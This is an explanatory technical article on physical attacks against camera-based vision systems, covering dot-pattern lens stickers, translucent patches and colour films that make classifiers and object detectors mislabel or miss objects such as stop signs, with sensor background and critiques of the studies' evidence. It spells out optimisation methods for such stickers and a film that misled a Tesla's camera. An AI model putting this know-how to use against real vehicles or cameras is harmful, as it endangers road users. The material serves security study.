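# Attacks on camera hardware: lens stickers, blinding light and electromagnetic injection

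## How a camera makes an image and where it can be attacked

Computer vision software extracts information from images, such as the positions of cars on a road, the identity of a face or the number in a barcode. A computer vision system can fail because of its software, because someone has altered the scene, for example by putting stickers on a road sign, or because of its camera. Researchers have caused failures through the camera by fixing small objects to the lens, by aiming light strong enough to overwhelm or damage the image sensor (the chip that turns light into an array of pixel values), and by using radio-frequency fields to induce false voltages in the camera's circuits and cables. Each method interferes with a different step in making an image, and that step largely determines what an attacker can change.

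### From light to numbers

A modern camera has three main parts: the lens, the image sensor and the image signal processor (Wang, Liang and colleagues, *ILLRAW*, 2026). The image signal processor is the hardware or software that turns raw sensor values into a viewable image. Light reaches the lens first, which focuses light from each point of the scene onto one point of the sensor, but only for objects within a certain range of distances. Something stuck to the lens is far outside that range, and light from the scene passes around it, so it appears in the picture as a faint, wide blur.

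The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, semiconductor elements that convert light into electric charge. One photodiode usually corresponds to one pixel. During the exposure, each photodiode collects charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, up to a limit called its full-well capacity. Smaller pixels hold less charge. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, put the width of a photodiode at roughly 4 micrometres in a single-lens reflex camera and at 1.5 micrometres or less in a smartphone. A pixel that has reached its maximum value is saturated, so more light doesn't change its value and any detail in that part of the scene is lost.

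Cameras adjust the exposure time to the brightness of the scene. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) explain in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* that a camera recording video at F frames per second cannot expose for longer than 1/F seconds without lowering the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, the limit is 33 milliseconds. In darker scenes the camera therefore raises the gain, the factor by which it amplifies the signal. This amplifies everything in the signal, including noise and any voltage that an attacker has induced upstream of the amplifier.

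An analogue-to-digital converter then maps each amplified voltage to a whole number. The number of bits sets how many levels are available. According to Delbracio and colleagues, a typical smartphone sensor distinguishes 1,024 levels (10 bits) and a single-lens reflex camera between 4,096 and 16,384 (12 to 14 bits). The resulting array of numbers is the raw image.

### CCD and CMOS readout

The two main types of image sensor handle the signal between the photodiodes and the converter quite differently, which matters a good deal for electromagnetic attacks.

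A CCD sensor moves the charge of all pixels in sequence to a shared output circuit. In the common interline-transfer design, the charge from every photodiode shifts at the end of the exposure into storage columns between the pixels. It then moves down one row at a time into a horizontal register, and along that register one pixel at a time to the output circuit, which converts it to a voltage. According to *GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the camera measures the output level just after a reset and again with the pixel's charge present, and keeps the difference, which removes several kinds of noise. It then corrects the black level and digitises the result. *GhostShot* gives sampling rates from 20 million pixels per second for low-resolution cameras to more than 75 million for high-definition television. This leaves between 50 and about 13 billionths of a second for each pixel.

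A CMOS sensor, now the dominant type, has an amplifier in each pixel, so each pixel converts its own charge to voltage. Jun (2023) describes the usual arrangement in *A Comprehensive Methodology for Optimizing Read-Out Timing and Reference DAC Offset*. The sensor selects one row of pixels and passes their voltages down the columns to thousands of converters, one per column, which digitise the whole row at once. Köhler and colleagues simplify this by drawing a complete measurement unit in every pixel. Some sensors do have a converter in each pixel, but Zhu and Jonathan (2024) note in *A Review of Image Sensors Used in Near-Infrared and Shortwave Infrared Fluorescence* that these are less popular because the additional transistors make the pixels larger.

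Jun calculates the timing for a sensor with 9,000 rows that takes 15 frames per second. Each row gets 1/(9,000 × 15) of a second, or 7.4 microseconds, to be read out, and the last row follows the first by almost a fifteenth of a second. Most CMOS sensors also stagger the exposure, starting each row slightly later than the one above it. Because of this rolling shutter, a brief flash can brighten some rows and leave others unchanged. An interline-transfer CCD exposes all its pixels at the same time.

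Köhler and colleagues argue from this layout that CCD sensors should be the more susceptible type to induced voltages. The charge travels a long way before it is amplified and measured, and the pixels pass through the output one at a time, so a disturbance at a given instant affects a particular pixel. CCD sensors have largely disappeared from phones and cars but are still used in astronomy, microscopy, medical diagnostics and industrial inspection.

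The raw image then travels from the sensor to the processor, typically a separate piece of hardware, over traces or a cable called the camera link. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) calls MIPI CSI-2 the de facto standard for such links. CSI-2 sends the image row by row, each row in its own data packet, with short packets to mark the start and end of the frame. Each data lane consists of two wires, and the receiver reads the difference between their voltages, so interference cancels out only if it changes both voltages equally.

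### Black level, colour and white balance

A pixel in total darkness reads slightly above zero, because heat frees some electrons in the silicon and the circuits add offsets of their own. The offset changes with temperature and with settings such as the gain, so a value fixed at the factory would soon be wrong. Manufacturers therefore cover some pixels at the edge of the array with an opaque layer. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that these optically black pixels are identical to the others except that light never reaches them. Their readings therefore give the camera's current dark level. If they average 64, the camera subtracts 64 from every pixel in the picture. In the CCD cameras that Ren and colleagues describe, an analogue circuit performs this subtraction before digitisation, while in the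 CMOS systems that Zhang and colleagues describe, it is the processor's first operation on the raw data. Since these pixels should hardly vary with the scene, Zhang and colleagues also use them to detect electromagnetic attacks.

The next step is colour. A photodiode measures only how much light arrives, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of colour filters over the grid. The usual mosaic is the Bayer filter, which Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. It repeats a block of two by two pixels with one red filter, one blue and two green, the extra green reflecting the human eye's greater sensitivity to that colour. A corner of such a sensor looks like this:

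| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | B | G | B | G | B | G |
| Row 2 | G | R | G | R | G | R |
| Row 3 | B | G | B | G | B | G |
| Row 4 | G | R | G | R | G | R |
| Row 5 | B | G | B | G | B | G |
| Row 6 | G | R | G | R | G | R |

Each pixel measures only one of the three colours, so demosaicing estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels that measured them. For example, a red pixel might read 90. If the four green pixels above, below and beside it read 110, 120, 118 and 112, a simple algorithm gives it their average, 115, as its green value. If the four blue pixels at its corners read 60, 64, 58 and 62, its blue value is 61. The finished pixel is then red 90, green 115, blue 61. Commercial algorithms work on the same principle but are more elaborate, for instance giving some neighbours more weight than others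 to keep edges sharp.

An attacker who falsifies one reading can affect several pixels, because the red reading in this example also feeds the red estimates of all eight pixels around it. The raw data also doesn't include colour labels, so the processor infers the colour of each value from its position alone. If row 2 went missing on the camera link, row 3 would take its place, and the processor would decode blue measurements as green and green measurements as red.

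White balance then scales the three colour channels to correct for the tint of the lighting, so that a white wall looks white under a yellowish lamp. According to Jiang, Ji and colleagues, most cameras use the grey-world algorithm, which assumes that the colours of a scene average out to grey and scales the channels to match. Because the average covers the whole frame, a strong false tint in one region can shift the colours everywhere else. Noise reduction and compression usually come last.

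### What the perception model receives and returns

Most perception models work on this processed picture, though some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, are trying to build detectors that take raw data directly. Research on camera attacks often involves two kinds of model, image classifiers and object detectors. An image classifier computes a score for each class it has learned, such as "keyboard" or "computer mouse", and labels the whole image with the highest-scoring class. An object detector also locates objects. It returns a list of rectangles, each with a class label and a confidence score, and the system normally ignores rectangles that score below a chosen threshold.

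Detectors can therefore go wrong in more ways than classifiers. Jiang, Ji and colleagues sort attack outcomes into three types: hiding, in which the model misses a real object; creating, in which it detects an object that is not there; and altering, in which it mislabels a real object. An attacker can hide an object without damaging the picture much, because pushing one score below the threshold is enough.

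Small changes can have this effect because of a well-documented weakness of neural networks. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often one that people barely notice, that someone has computed in order to make a model err. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, give the standard formulation. Let *f* be the classifier and *x* an image that it labels correctly. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

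*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is a limit small enough to keep it inconspicuous. The usual method is to search for the δ that most increases the model's loss, the number that training tries to make small. Two variants matter for cameras. In targeted misclassification the attacker wants one particular wrong class, so the search also rewards a high score for that class. A universal perturbation is a single fixed δ that causes errors across many images. Something stuck to a lens has to be universal, since it cannot change from frame to frame.

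This formulation lets the attacker set every pixel independently, but attacks on camera hardware give far less control. Blurred dots on a lens cannot reproduce the fine pixel-level patterns typical of digital attacks, and light that saturates the sensor is even less precise.

### Before and after the transducer

The component of a sensor that converts a physical quantity into an electrical signal is its transducer. In a camera the photodiodes do this work. Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on the analogue parts of sensors, classify attacks by whether the false signal enters at or before the transducer (pre-transducer) or after it (post-transducer). Their model treats a sensor as a chain of components. Component number *i* receives a signal *x*ᵢ together with some noise *n*ᵢ, and produces the input of the next component:

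*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ).

An attacker adds a chosen term to the noise at one or more points. An attack at the transducer (*i* = 1) is pre-transducer, and an attack at any later component is post-transducer. In both cases, the component processes the sum, and no later component separates the true part from the false. Yan and colleagues call this a "chain of blind trust".

A lens attachment acts on light before the lens focuses it. It emits no signal, so it does not quite meet Yan and colleagues' definition of an attack on a sensor, but it clearly belongs on the pre-transducer side. Blinding light acts at the pixels, and the survey lists it as a pre-transducer attack that works by saturation. Both methods deliver false information as light, which is what the sensor measures.

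Electromagnetic injection is a post-transducer attack that uses radio-frequency fields to induce voltages in a camera's circuits. It requires no line of sight, because traces and cables act as unintended antennas. In a CCD camera, the induced voltage can add to the signal on its way to the converter, and a pixel brightened in this way is indistinguishable from one that received more light. In a CMOS camera, attackers have also targeted the camera link, where the image is already digital. The link still carries the image as voltages, and the receiving chip must convert each voltage to a 0 or a 1. *SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 80 papers on electromagnetic attacks, therefore treats a digital input as a special kind of analogue-to-digital converter that can be manipulated in the same way.

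### Why a compromised camera differs from a doctored scene

Most earlier physical attacks on vision models altered an object. Li and colleagues cite stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a printed patch that made it label whatever lay next to the patch as a toaster. Such attacks work only where the attacker has prepared the scene, and anyone looking at the sign can see the stickers. An attack on the camera disturbs the image without changing any object, so it can affect anything in view wherever the camera points.

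A sticker on the lens can affect more objects than a sticker on a sign, but less precisely, and an affected object is not necessarily misclassified. The stickers of Li and colleagues target one class of object at a time. A fixed pattern on the lens has to work on that class at many distances and angles, whereas a sticker on a sign moves with the sign.

The other difference is that encryption, digital signatures and checksums can show only that data have not changed since some point after digitisation. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, observe that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital devices, but that no method authenticates the measurement itself or the analogue connection behind it. If a sticker, a laser or an induced voltage alters a pixel's value before the converter digitises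 it, the camera computes a valid checksum for the false value.

Interference on the camera link is an exception. The receiver can detect the errors because the false voltages arrive after the sensor has computed its checksums. Detecting the errors does not repair the image, however. In experiments by Jiang, Ji and colleagues, a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, recognised the damaged rows, discarded them and recorded an error. It then processed the rest of the frame as if it were complete.

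## Dot stickers that make a classifier see the wrong object

Li and colleagues at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence presented the first attack through the lens at a machine-learning conference in 2019. Their lens sticker is a mostly transparent film with a few small coloured dots, which tint parts of every picture the camera takes. If the dots have the right positions and colours, a classifier will often label a keyboard as a computer mouse. The team attacked ResNet-50, a 50-layer neural network from 2015 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection.

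### How the lens blurs a dot

A dot on the lens appears blurred because the light reaching each pixel passes through a wide area of the front glass, and the areas for neighbouring pixels overlap almost completely. The dot therefore blocks a little of the light to many pixels instead of all the light to a few.

Reg Willson of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked out the geometry for dust particles in *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2008). A pixel loses light in proportion to how much of its light bundle's cross-section the particle covers. A particle half as wide as the bundle covers a quarter of its area, so the pixels behind it become 25% darker. A particle a quarter as wide covers one sixteenth and darkens them by about 6%. The spot in the picture does not shrink to match, because the lens's aperture (the opening that admits the light) determines its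 outline. Square and star-shaped particles of the same area therefore leave the same round spot.

Printed dots behave the same way. Li and colleagues found that below a certain size, shrinking a dot makes its patch fainter but not smaller. Two dots close together merge into a single patch. As a result, a sticker cannot produce fine patterns in the image, no matter how precisely it is printed.

A wider aperture widens the bundles of light, so the same dot covers a smaller share of each and leaves a broader, paler patch. Willson simulated dust at three aperture settings, and the results resembled real photographs at each. A sticker made for one setting would therefore produce different patches at another, although many webcams and phones have a fixed aperture.

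Besides blocking light, dirt on a lens scatters stray light into the picture. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, combine both effects in one equation:

*I* = *I*₀ · *a* + *c* · *b*

Here *I*₀ is the picture a clean lens would give, *a* is the fraction of light that gets through at each pixel, *b* describes how strongly the dirt scatters light into that pixel, and *c* is the total light that falls on the lens from all directions. Because the dirt is far out of focus, *a* and *b* change only gradually across the picture. Edges in the scene therefore stay sharp and a person can still recognise what is there, which makes a sticker less noticeable.

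### A formula for one dot

Li and colleagues simulate a dot by alpha blending, the standard way of laying a translucent colour over a picture. The new value of the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is a weighted average of its old value *x* and the dot's colour γ:

new value = (1 − α) · *x* + α · γ

The weight α is the dot's opacity at that pixel. It is highest at the centre of the dot and falls off smoothly:

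α = α_max · exp(−*d*^β), with *d* = [(*i* − *i*_c)² + (*j* − *j*_c)²] / *r*²

The centre of the dot is at (*i*_c, *j*_c), and α_max is the opacity there. The radius *r* sets the width of the dot. At a distance *r* from the centre, *d* equals 1 and the opacity is 37% of its maximum. The falloff exponent β controls the shape of the edge. A value of 1 gives a bell curve, and higher values give a flatter middle and a steeper edge.

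As an example, take a maximum opacity of 0.3, a falloff exponent of 1 and a radius of 40 pixels. Let the scene be plain grey, with red, green and blue values of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and let the dot be red, with values of 220, 40 and 40. At the centre, the new red value is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 220 = 150, and the new green and blue values are 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 40 = 96. Further out, the calculation gives:

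| Distance from the centre | *d* | Opacity α | Red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0 | 0.30 | 150, 96, 96 |
| 40 pixels | 1 | 0.11 | 131, 111, 111 |
| 80 pixels | 4 | 0.0055 | 121, 120, 120 |

The dot is practically invisible 80 pixels from its center. Its visible patch is about 100 pixels across, almost half the width of the 224-pixel images that ResNet-50 usually receives. The simulation adds several dots by applying the formula once per dot, each time to the previous output. A second dot of the same kind on the same spot would raise the central red value from 150 to 171.

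Blending has nearly the same form as Gu and colleagues' equation, with 1 − α in place of *a* and αγ in place of *c* · *b*, but αγ is fixed, while the light scattered by a real layer on the lens increases with *c*. Gu and colleagues confirmed this dependence by projecting shifted checkerboards onto a scene and photographing it through a dirty lens. Their prediction matched the photographs with an average error of 0.6%. They also note that *c* often exceeds the average brightness of the picture, since the lens receives light from outside the frame. If printed dots scatter light as dirt does, a lamp just out of view could change their colour in the image while the scene looks much the same. Automatic exposure corrects for the brightness of the scene but not for this colour change.

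### Fitting the formula to printed dots

A simulation helps an attacker only if the printed sticker produces the same patches, so Li and colleagues fitted the formula to 50 printed dots before designing an attack. They compared the camera's view through a dot with a simulation that applied the formula to the clean view. They then adjusted the parameters by gradient descent, changing each a little at a time in whichever direction improved the match.

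They measured the match using structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and scores identical images as 1. It suits this purpose better than counting differing pixels, because the overall shape and shading of a patch matter more here than small errors in single pixels.

An attacker can choose a dot's position and pick from the available colours, but its opacity, blur radius and falloff depend on the lens, the film and the printer. After the fit, the team therefore fixed those three values for the rest of the procedure. The method also uses a colour transformation to account for how the lens changes a printed colour. Without such limits, the search might settle on a strongly opaque dot with a hard edge, which no sticker could produce.

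Han, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, faced the same problem when they replaced the sticker with a small transparent display in front of the lens. They adopted the dot model but found that a computed pattern fails if an attacker displays it unchanged, because the display and the camera alter its colours and blur it. They trained a neural network to predict those changes from 10,000 pairs of intended and photographed patterns. The network learned a reliable mapping only after they fixed everything except each dot's position and colour, the same two properties that Li and colleagues had left free.

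### Choosing the dots

The dots have to act as a universal perturbation and also produce the label the attacker wants. Let *y* be the true class, *y*_target the class the attacker wants, and π(*x*; θ) the picture *x* after the simulation has added dots with positions and colours θ. Li and colleagues look for the θ that maximises

Σ [ ℓ(*f*(π(*x*; θ)), *y*) − ℓ(*f*(π(*x*; θ)), *y*_target) ],

where the sum runs over the training pictures of the true class, *f* is the classifier and ℓ its loss for a given label. The loss is large when the classifier gives that label a low probability. The first term therefore grows as the true class becomes less likely, and the subtracted term shrinks as the target becomes more likely.

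If the classifier gives a clean picture a 90% probability of "keyboard" and 5% of "mouse", the expression in brackets is 0.11 − 3.00 = −2.89 under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the dots change the probabilities to 30% and 60%, the expression rises to 1.20 − 0.51 = +0.69. Summing over many pictures makes the attack universal within the class, because dots that raise the expression for one picture but lower it for most others get a low total. The sum contains only pictures of the true class, so it does not control how the sticker affects other objects.

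Gradient descent alone handles this problem poorly. Li and colleagues found that the score has many separate peaks as a function of the dots' positions and colours, so a search that only follows the gradient can easily stop at a low one. Han and colleagues found their results highly sensitive to the starting positions. Both teams therefore began with a coarse search that needs no gradients.

Li and colleagues let each dot occupy any point on a 45 by 45 grid and have any of 10 colours, which makes 20,250 options per dot. Trying every combination of six dots would take about 7 × 10²⁵ evaluations. The team instead used a greedy search, which optimises one dot at a time while holding the others fixed. One pass over six dots takes only 121,500 evaluations, each averaged over many pictures. This does not guarantee the best combination, because the ideal first dot may work poorly with the second.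 On a 224-pixel image the grid points would lie about 5 pixels apart, which is small compared with the blur, so the grid barely weakens the attack. Finally, the team fine-tuned the positions by gradient descent.

### Results on ImageNet photographs

Li and colleagues first tested the dots in software, on ImageNet test photographs. No sticker or camera was involved. With six simulated dots, Li and colleagues report these results:

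| True class | Target class | Correct without dots | Correct with dots | Target class with dots | Other wrong class with dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 85% | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 64% | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| Street sign | 50 random classes | 64% | 18% | 33% | 49% |
| 50 random classes | 50 random classes | 74% | 42% | 31% | 27% |

The last row is the fairest summary, because the researchers did not pick the classes by hand. The dots in that test made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label to just under a third of the photographs, and it still labeled 42% correctly.

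Much of the last column reflects mistakes that ResNet-50 also makes on clean photographs. It mislabelled 15% of the clean keyboards, and with the dots it put 16% in classes other than "keyboard" and "mouse". For the random classes, the figures are 26% and 27%. In both cases, nearly all the drop in accuracy came from images being labelled as the target class. Random damage to the pictures would have spread the errors over many classes. In the third row, however, errors outside the target class rose from 36% to 49%.

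In a further digital test, increasing the number of dots from one to ten raised the rate of targeted misclassification from 27.9% to 49.6%. In the paper's abstract, Li and colleagues describe the higher figure as a result for "physically-realizable attacks". The phrase means that a printer could produce such dots, but the 49.6% comes from the simulation.

The best evidence on dot size comes from *AdvRain* by Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023), who designed a similar sticker with blurred, transparent "raindrops" instead of coloured dots. They too tested it in simulation, and they counted any wrong class as a success. They used only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly without drops, so accuracy started at 100%. Twenty drops with a radius of 10 pixels reduced the accuracy of VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, to 59%. Increasing the radius to 15 pixels reduced it to 37%, and doubling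 the number of 10-pixel drops to forty reduced it to 39%.

Adding dots strengthens the attack but makes the change to the picture more obvious, which limits how many an attacker can use if the picture must look normal. In the same experiments, the structural similarity between clean and altered images fell from 0.89 with ten dots to 0.69 with forty.

### Results with a real sticker

For the physical test, Li and colleagues printed stickers, put them on a consumer webcam and filmed real objects from varying angles and distances. ResNet-50 classified every frame. They recorded five videos of 1,000 frames, each with a sticker made for one pair of classes:

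| Object filmed | Target class | Frames labelled as the target | Frames labelled correctly | Frames with another wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 548 | 271 | 181 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 522 | 320 | 158 |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 605 | 194 | 201 |
| Street sign | Envelope | 525 | 222 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 427 | 330 | 243 |
| All five | | 2,627 | 1,337 | 1,036 |

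Across all frames, the classifier gave the attacker's label to 52.5% and the correct label to 26.7%. The success rate ranged from 43% for the mug to 61% for the street sign, which the attack aimed to have labeled as a guitar pick. The attack clearly still worked when moved from simulation to a real lens, whereas many digital attacks fail when made physical.

These rates are higher than the digital ones for the same pairs of classes, at 55% against 36% for a keyboard seen as a mouse and 61% against 34% for a street sign seen as a guitar pick. This doesn't show that real stickers work better than simulated ones, because the ImageNet photographs show many keyboards in many settings, while a video shows one keyboard in one place. A sticker that works on that keyboard at all will probably work in a large share of the frames.

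The 5,000 frames are much weaker evidence than 5,000 separate trials would be, because each frame is nearly identical to the one before. They come from five videos of 1,000 frames, each about 33 seconds long at 30 frames per second, so the experiment is closer to five trials, with three kinds of object. A different mug or different lighting could change a video's result considerably, and five videos are too few to tell by how much.

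### Missing comparisons

The table of physical results doesn't include the same objects filmed without a sticker. On their conference slides, Li and colleagues write that ResNet-50 recognised the street sign through a clear lens "with only minor errors", but they don't say how many, so readers can't calculate how much the sticker reduced accuracy. The average loss would be 68 percentage points if the classifier was correct on 95% of the frames without the sticker, and 43 if it was correct on 70%.

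The missing baseline matters less for some targets than for others. A classifier would hardly call a street sign a guitar pick 605 times in 1,000 by accident, so that result is convincing without one. The keyboard results are harder to interpret, because a space bar is part of a keyboard and a picture of a keyboard may well show a mouse beside it. Some of those 522 and 548 frames might have received the same label through a clean lens. The digital tests avoid this problem by pairing classes at random, but the physical tests do not.

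A second useful comparison would have been a sticker with the same number of dots in random places, to separate the effect of the design from that of merely dirtying the lens. Guesmi and colleagues made this comparison for their simulated raindrops. One random arrangement lowered accuracy by only 3 percentage points, another that their search had not optimised lowered it by 23, and the optimised one lowered it by 60. The positions therefore matter a lot, at least in simulation and for an attacker who will accept any error. Because the effect of unoptimised drops can vary so widely, a fair control would need many random arrangements.

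### What the attacker must know in advance

Li and colleagues assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has a full copy of the classifier, including its internal weights. Fine-tuning by gradient requires the weights, and the greedy search needs the classifier's output for thousands of candidate dots. Li and colleagues tested the stickers only on the model they had designed them for, so their experiments do not show how well a sticker would work if the attacker had to guess which model a camera system uses.

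The display experiments of Han and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They designed patterns on one model and tried them on others, using miniature traffic signs. In dim light (120 lux), patterns designed on ResNet-50 made the object detectors YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN miss the stop sign in 68% and 98% of cases, respectively. At 600 lux, the rates dropped to 14% and 33%. Patterns designed on the detectors had a 0% success rate against ResNet-50 at both light levels. Google Vision, a commercial image recognition service, did not return "Stop Sign" among its top predictions for any of the altered images.

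Transfer is therefore possible but hard to predict. A printed sticker would probably do worse, because Han and colleagues used 100 dots and a display that adds its own light. They also counted any wrong label as a success, which is easier to get from an unfamiliar model than a specific wrong label.

The attacker also needs to know the camera. Guesmi and colleagues list exact sticker placement and differences in lenses, coatings and sensor resolution among the limits of their design. Han and colleagues say that each of their patterns works only on the camera they prepared it for. Both points apply to dots on a film, because their opacity and blur are fitted to one combination of lens and printer. A misplaced sticker shifts all the patches together. A small shift may weaken the attack only a little because each patch is broad, but Li and colleagues do not report how success falls as the placement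 error grows.

Each sticker targets only one class, so the attacker has to choose which kind of object to attack. Han and colleagues compared a fixed pattern designed for all 17 types of traffic sign in their data with a display that switched to a separate pattern for each type. Over 1,000 simulated routes with about 100 signs each, the fixed pattern had a markedly lower success rate. A few soft patches apparently cannot make the classifier mistake many different classes at once.

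### Replications and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the physical experiment with printed dots and an independent camera. A programmer's partial reimplementation on GitHub, written with advice from Juncheng Li, reproduces the digital part for a single photograph. Before the attack, "street sign" had the highest score, 13.7, and "harvester" scored 6.1. After the program added nine dots, "harvester" scored 14.1 and "street sign" was no longer among the top ten. This confirms that smooth coloured patches can make ResNet-50 misclassify a photograph, but it does not test the sticker, because the program optimised the dots for one picture and left out the limits that make them printable.

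Other groups have applied the idea to different tasks. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi and colleagues, 2021) describes a lens sticker that stops an object detector from finding stop signs. In simulations by Guesmi and colleagues, the raindrops lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 59 percentage points and that of Inception v4, a network from 2016, by 57 points. More than one network therefore has this weakness, but all of these classifiers belong to the same generation of convolutional networks, which build up their classifications from small local filters.

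Many recent systems instead use vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. The closest physical evidence on these models concerns light in the scene rather than stickers. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) reports that triangular patches of light misled several versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP made errors in a larger share of frames than OpenAI's original CLIP. Under the same kind of light, a captioning model described "a bowl on a shelf" as "a coffee table with a built-in sink". These results suggest that broad, simple changes to an image can still cause errors in newer models. However, a patch of light has a definite edge, which a dot on a lens cannot have, and since the versions of CLIP differed from one another, a success rate measured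 on ResNet-50 may not apply to any of them.

Researchers also disagree about how inconspicuous the dots are. On their slides, Li and colleagues call the blurs in the webcam picture "very inconspicuous". He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, object that a printed sticker puts the same visible mark on every frame and that an unfamiliar film on a lens has no innocent explanation. They were proposing scratches as a stealthier alternative and did not test the stickers. Still, the first part of their objection follows from the design. A pattern that never moves is easy to overlook in a single photograph but much easier to spot in a video, where everything behind it changes.

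## Other lens attachments and what they can do

Li and colleagues' dot sticker makes a classifier mistake one kind of object for another. Later researchers designed lens attachments for other purposes, such as hiding an object or making a car look farther away than it is. Some used extra lenses or scratches in the glass instead of printed film.

### Hiding stop signs from a detector

Zolfi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University designed *The Translucent Patch* to make an object detector miss stop signs but still detect cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to change which class scores highest. But a detector such as YOLOv5, the model they attacked, examines thousands of candidate rectangles in every picture, and several usually fit the same sign. The detector reports the sign if even one of these scores above the threshold, so the patch has to suppress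 them all, wherever the sign appears and whatever its size.

The patch is a transparent film with eight blurred ovals, each at most 40% opaque. Zolfi and colleagues simulate the ovals with nearly the same blending formula as the dots, but their search also adjusts the size and slant of each shape. It looks for the design with the lowest total loss:

*L* = 0.74 · *L*_target + 0.15 · *L*_overlap + 0.10 · *L*_others + 0.01 · *L*_print

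They found the four weights by trying many combinations.

*L*_target is the detector's confidence in the stop sign. YOLO models compute it by multiplying the probability that a rectangle contains an object by the probability that the object is a stop sign. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the confidence is 0.72. If the patch lowers both to 0.6, the confidence falls to 0.36, which is below the 0.4 threshold used in these experiments, so the sign would disappear from the output.

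*L*_overlap measures how well the detector's rectangle matches the rectangle marking the sign's true position. It is the area the two rectangles share, divided by the total area they cover. Two squares of the same size, one shifted sideways by half its width, score one third. Lowering this value pushes the detector to report the sign in the wrong place, which standard tests also count as an error.

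*L*_others is the average change in confidence for the other classes in the picture. An opaque film would satisfy the first two terms perfectly, but this term penalises the film's effect on the other classes. *L*_print is the distance between the patch's colours and the nearest colours an ordinary printer can produce.

Zolfi and colleagues used about 1,750 street pictures with stop signs. They optimised the patch on two collections and tested it on a third, which consists of frames from American driving videos. Their measure was average precision, which combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%. They also tried the finished patch on two detectors that had played no part in its design. These are the results in simulation:

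| Detector | Stop signs, no patch | Stop signs, patch | Other classes, no patch | Other classes, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (used for the design) | 95.2% | 52.7% | 100% | 82.7% |
| YOLOv2 | 81.5% | 57.4% | 59.1% | 54.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.3% | 54.5% | 78.3% | 70.4% |

The patch transferred surprisingly well to Faster R-CNN, which lost 40 percentage points on stop signs, compared with 42 for YOLOv5. The 100% in the first row is an artefact, because the test pictures had labels only for traffic signs and the team used YOLOv5 itself to label everything else.

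More or darker ovals hide more stop signs but also lower precision more for other classes. With three ovals, average precision for stop signs was still 91%. With fifteen, it was 48%, and precision for the other classes had dropped to 72%. When the maximum opacity was raised to 90%, precision was 37% for stop signs and 70% for the other classes.

### The patch on a real lens

For the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues printed the patch, put it on a webcam and pointed the webcam at a computer screen showing the driving videos. They counted how many of the objects that the detector found through a clean lens it missed through each of four films:

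| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Ovals with random positions and colours | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The random ovals provide the control that Li and colleagues' physical experiment lacked. Any eight coloured blobs on the lens would probably have caused about half of the missed stop signs. Optimising the patch doubled the number of misses and lowered performance on other objects by only 2 more percentage points, so the patch is selective, but its effect is modest.

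The 42.3% is the share of signs missed at a fixed threshold, while the 42.5-point loss in simulation is a drop in average precision. The paper presents the two as a close match, but since they measure different things, their agreement is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. The screen also made the test easier than a street would, because its range of brightness is limited and there is no sun or street lamp just outside the frame to scatter light off the film.

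Zolfi and colleagues observed that in most scenes the detector did find the stop sign, but very late, so many of the misses must come from early in the approach. A car would probably still detect the sign, but with less time to brake.

### Colour films and raindrops

The plain films in the table are useless to an attacker who wants the camera to seem to be working normally, since they hide more than 80% of everything else. But the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model to use them, and they worked on a commercial car. When Zolfi and colleagues put a cyan film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X, the car's display showed a red traffic light as green. With a red film, the car failed to detect a stop sign. A red film makes white letters look red too, which probably removes their contrast with the sign. Zolfi and colleagues describe these tests as a proof of concept and don't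 report how many trials they ran.

Other researchers have tried to optimise the film's properties. Guesmi and colleagues describe one such method, Adversarial Color Film, which Hu and Shi proposed in 2022 for attacking image classifiers by day and night. A single-colour film has few properties to adjust, so it cannot disrupt some classes while leaving others unaffected, as separate ovals can.

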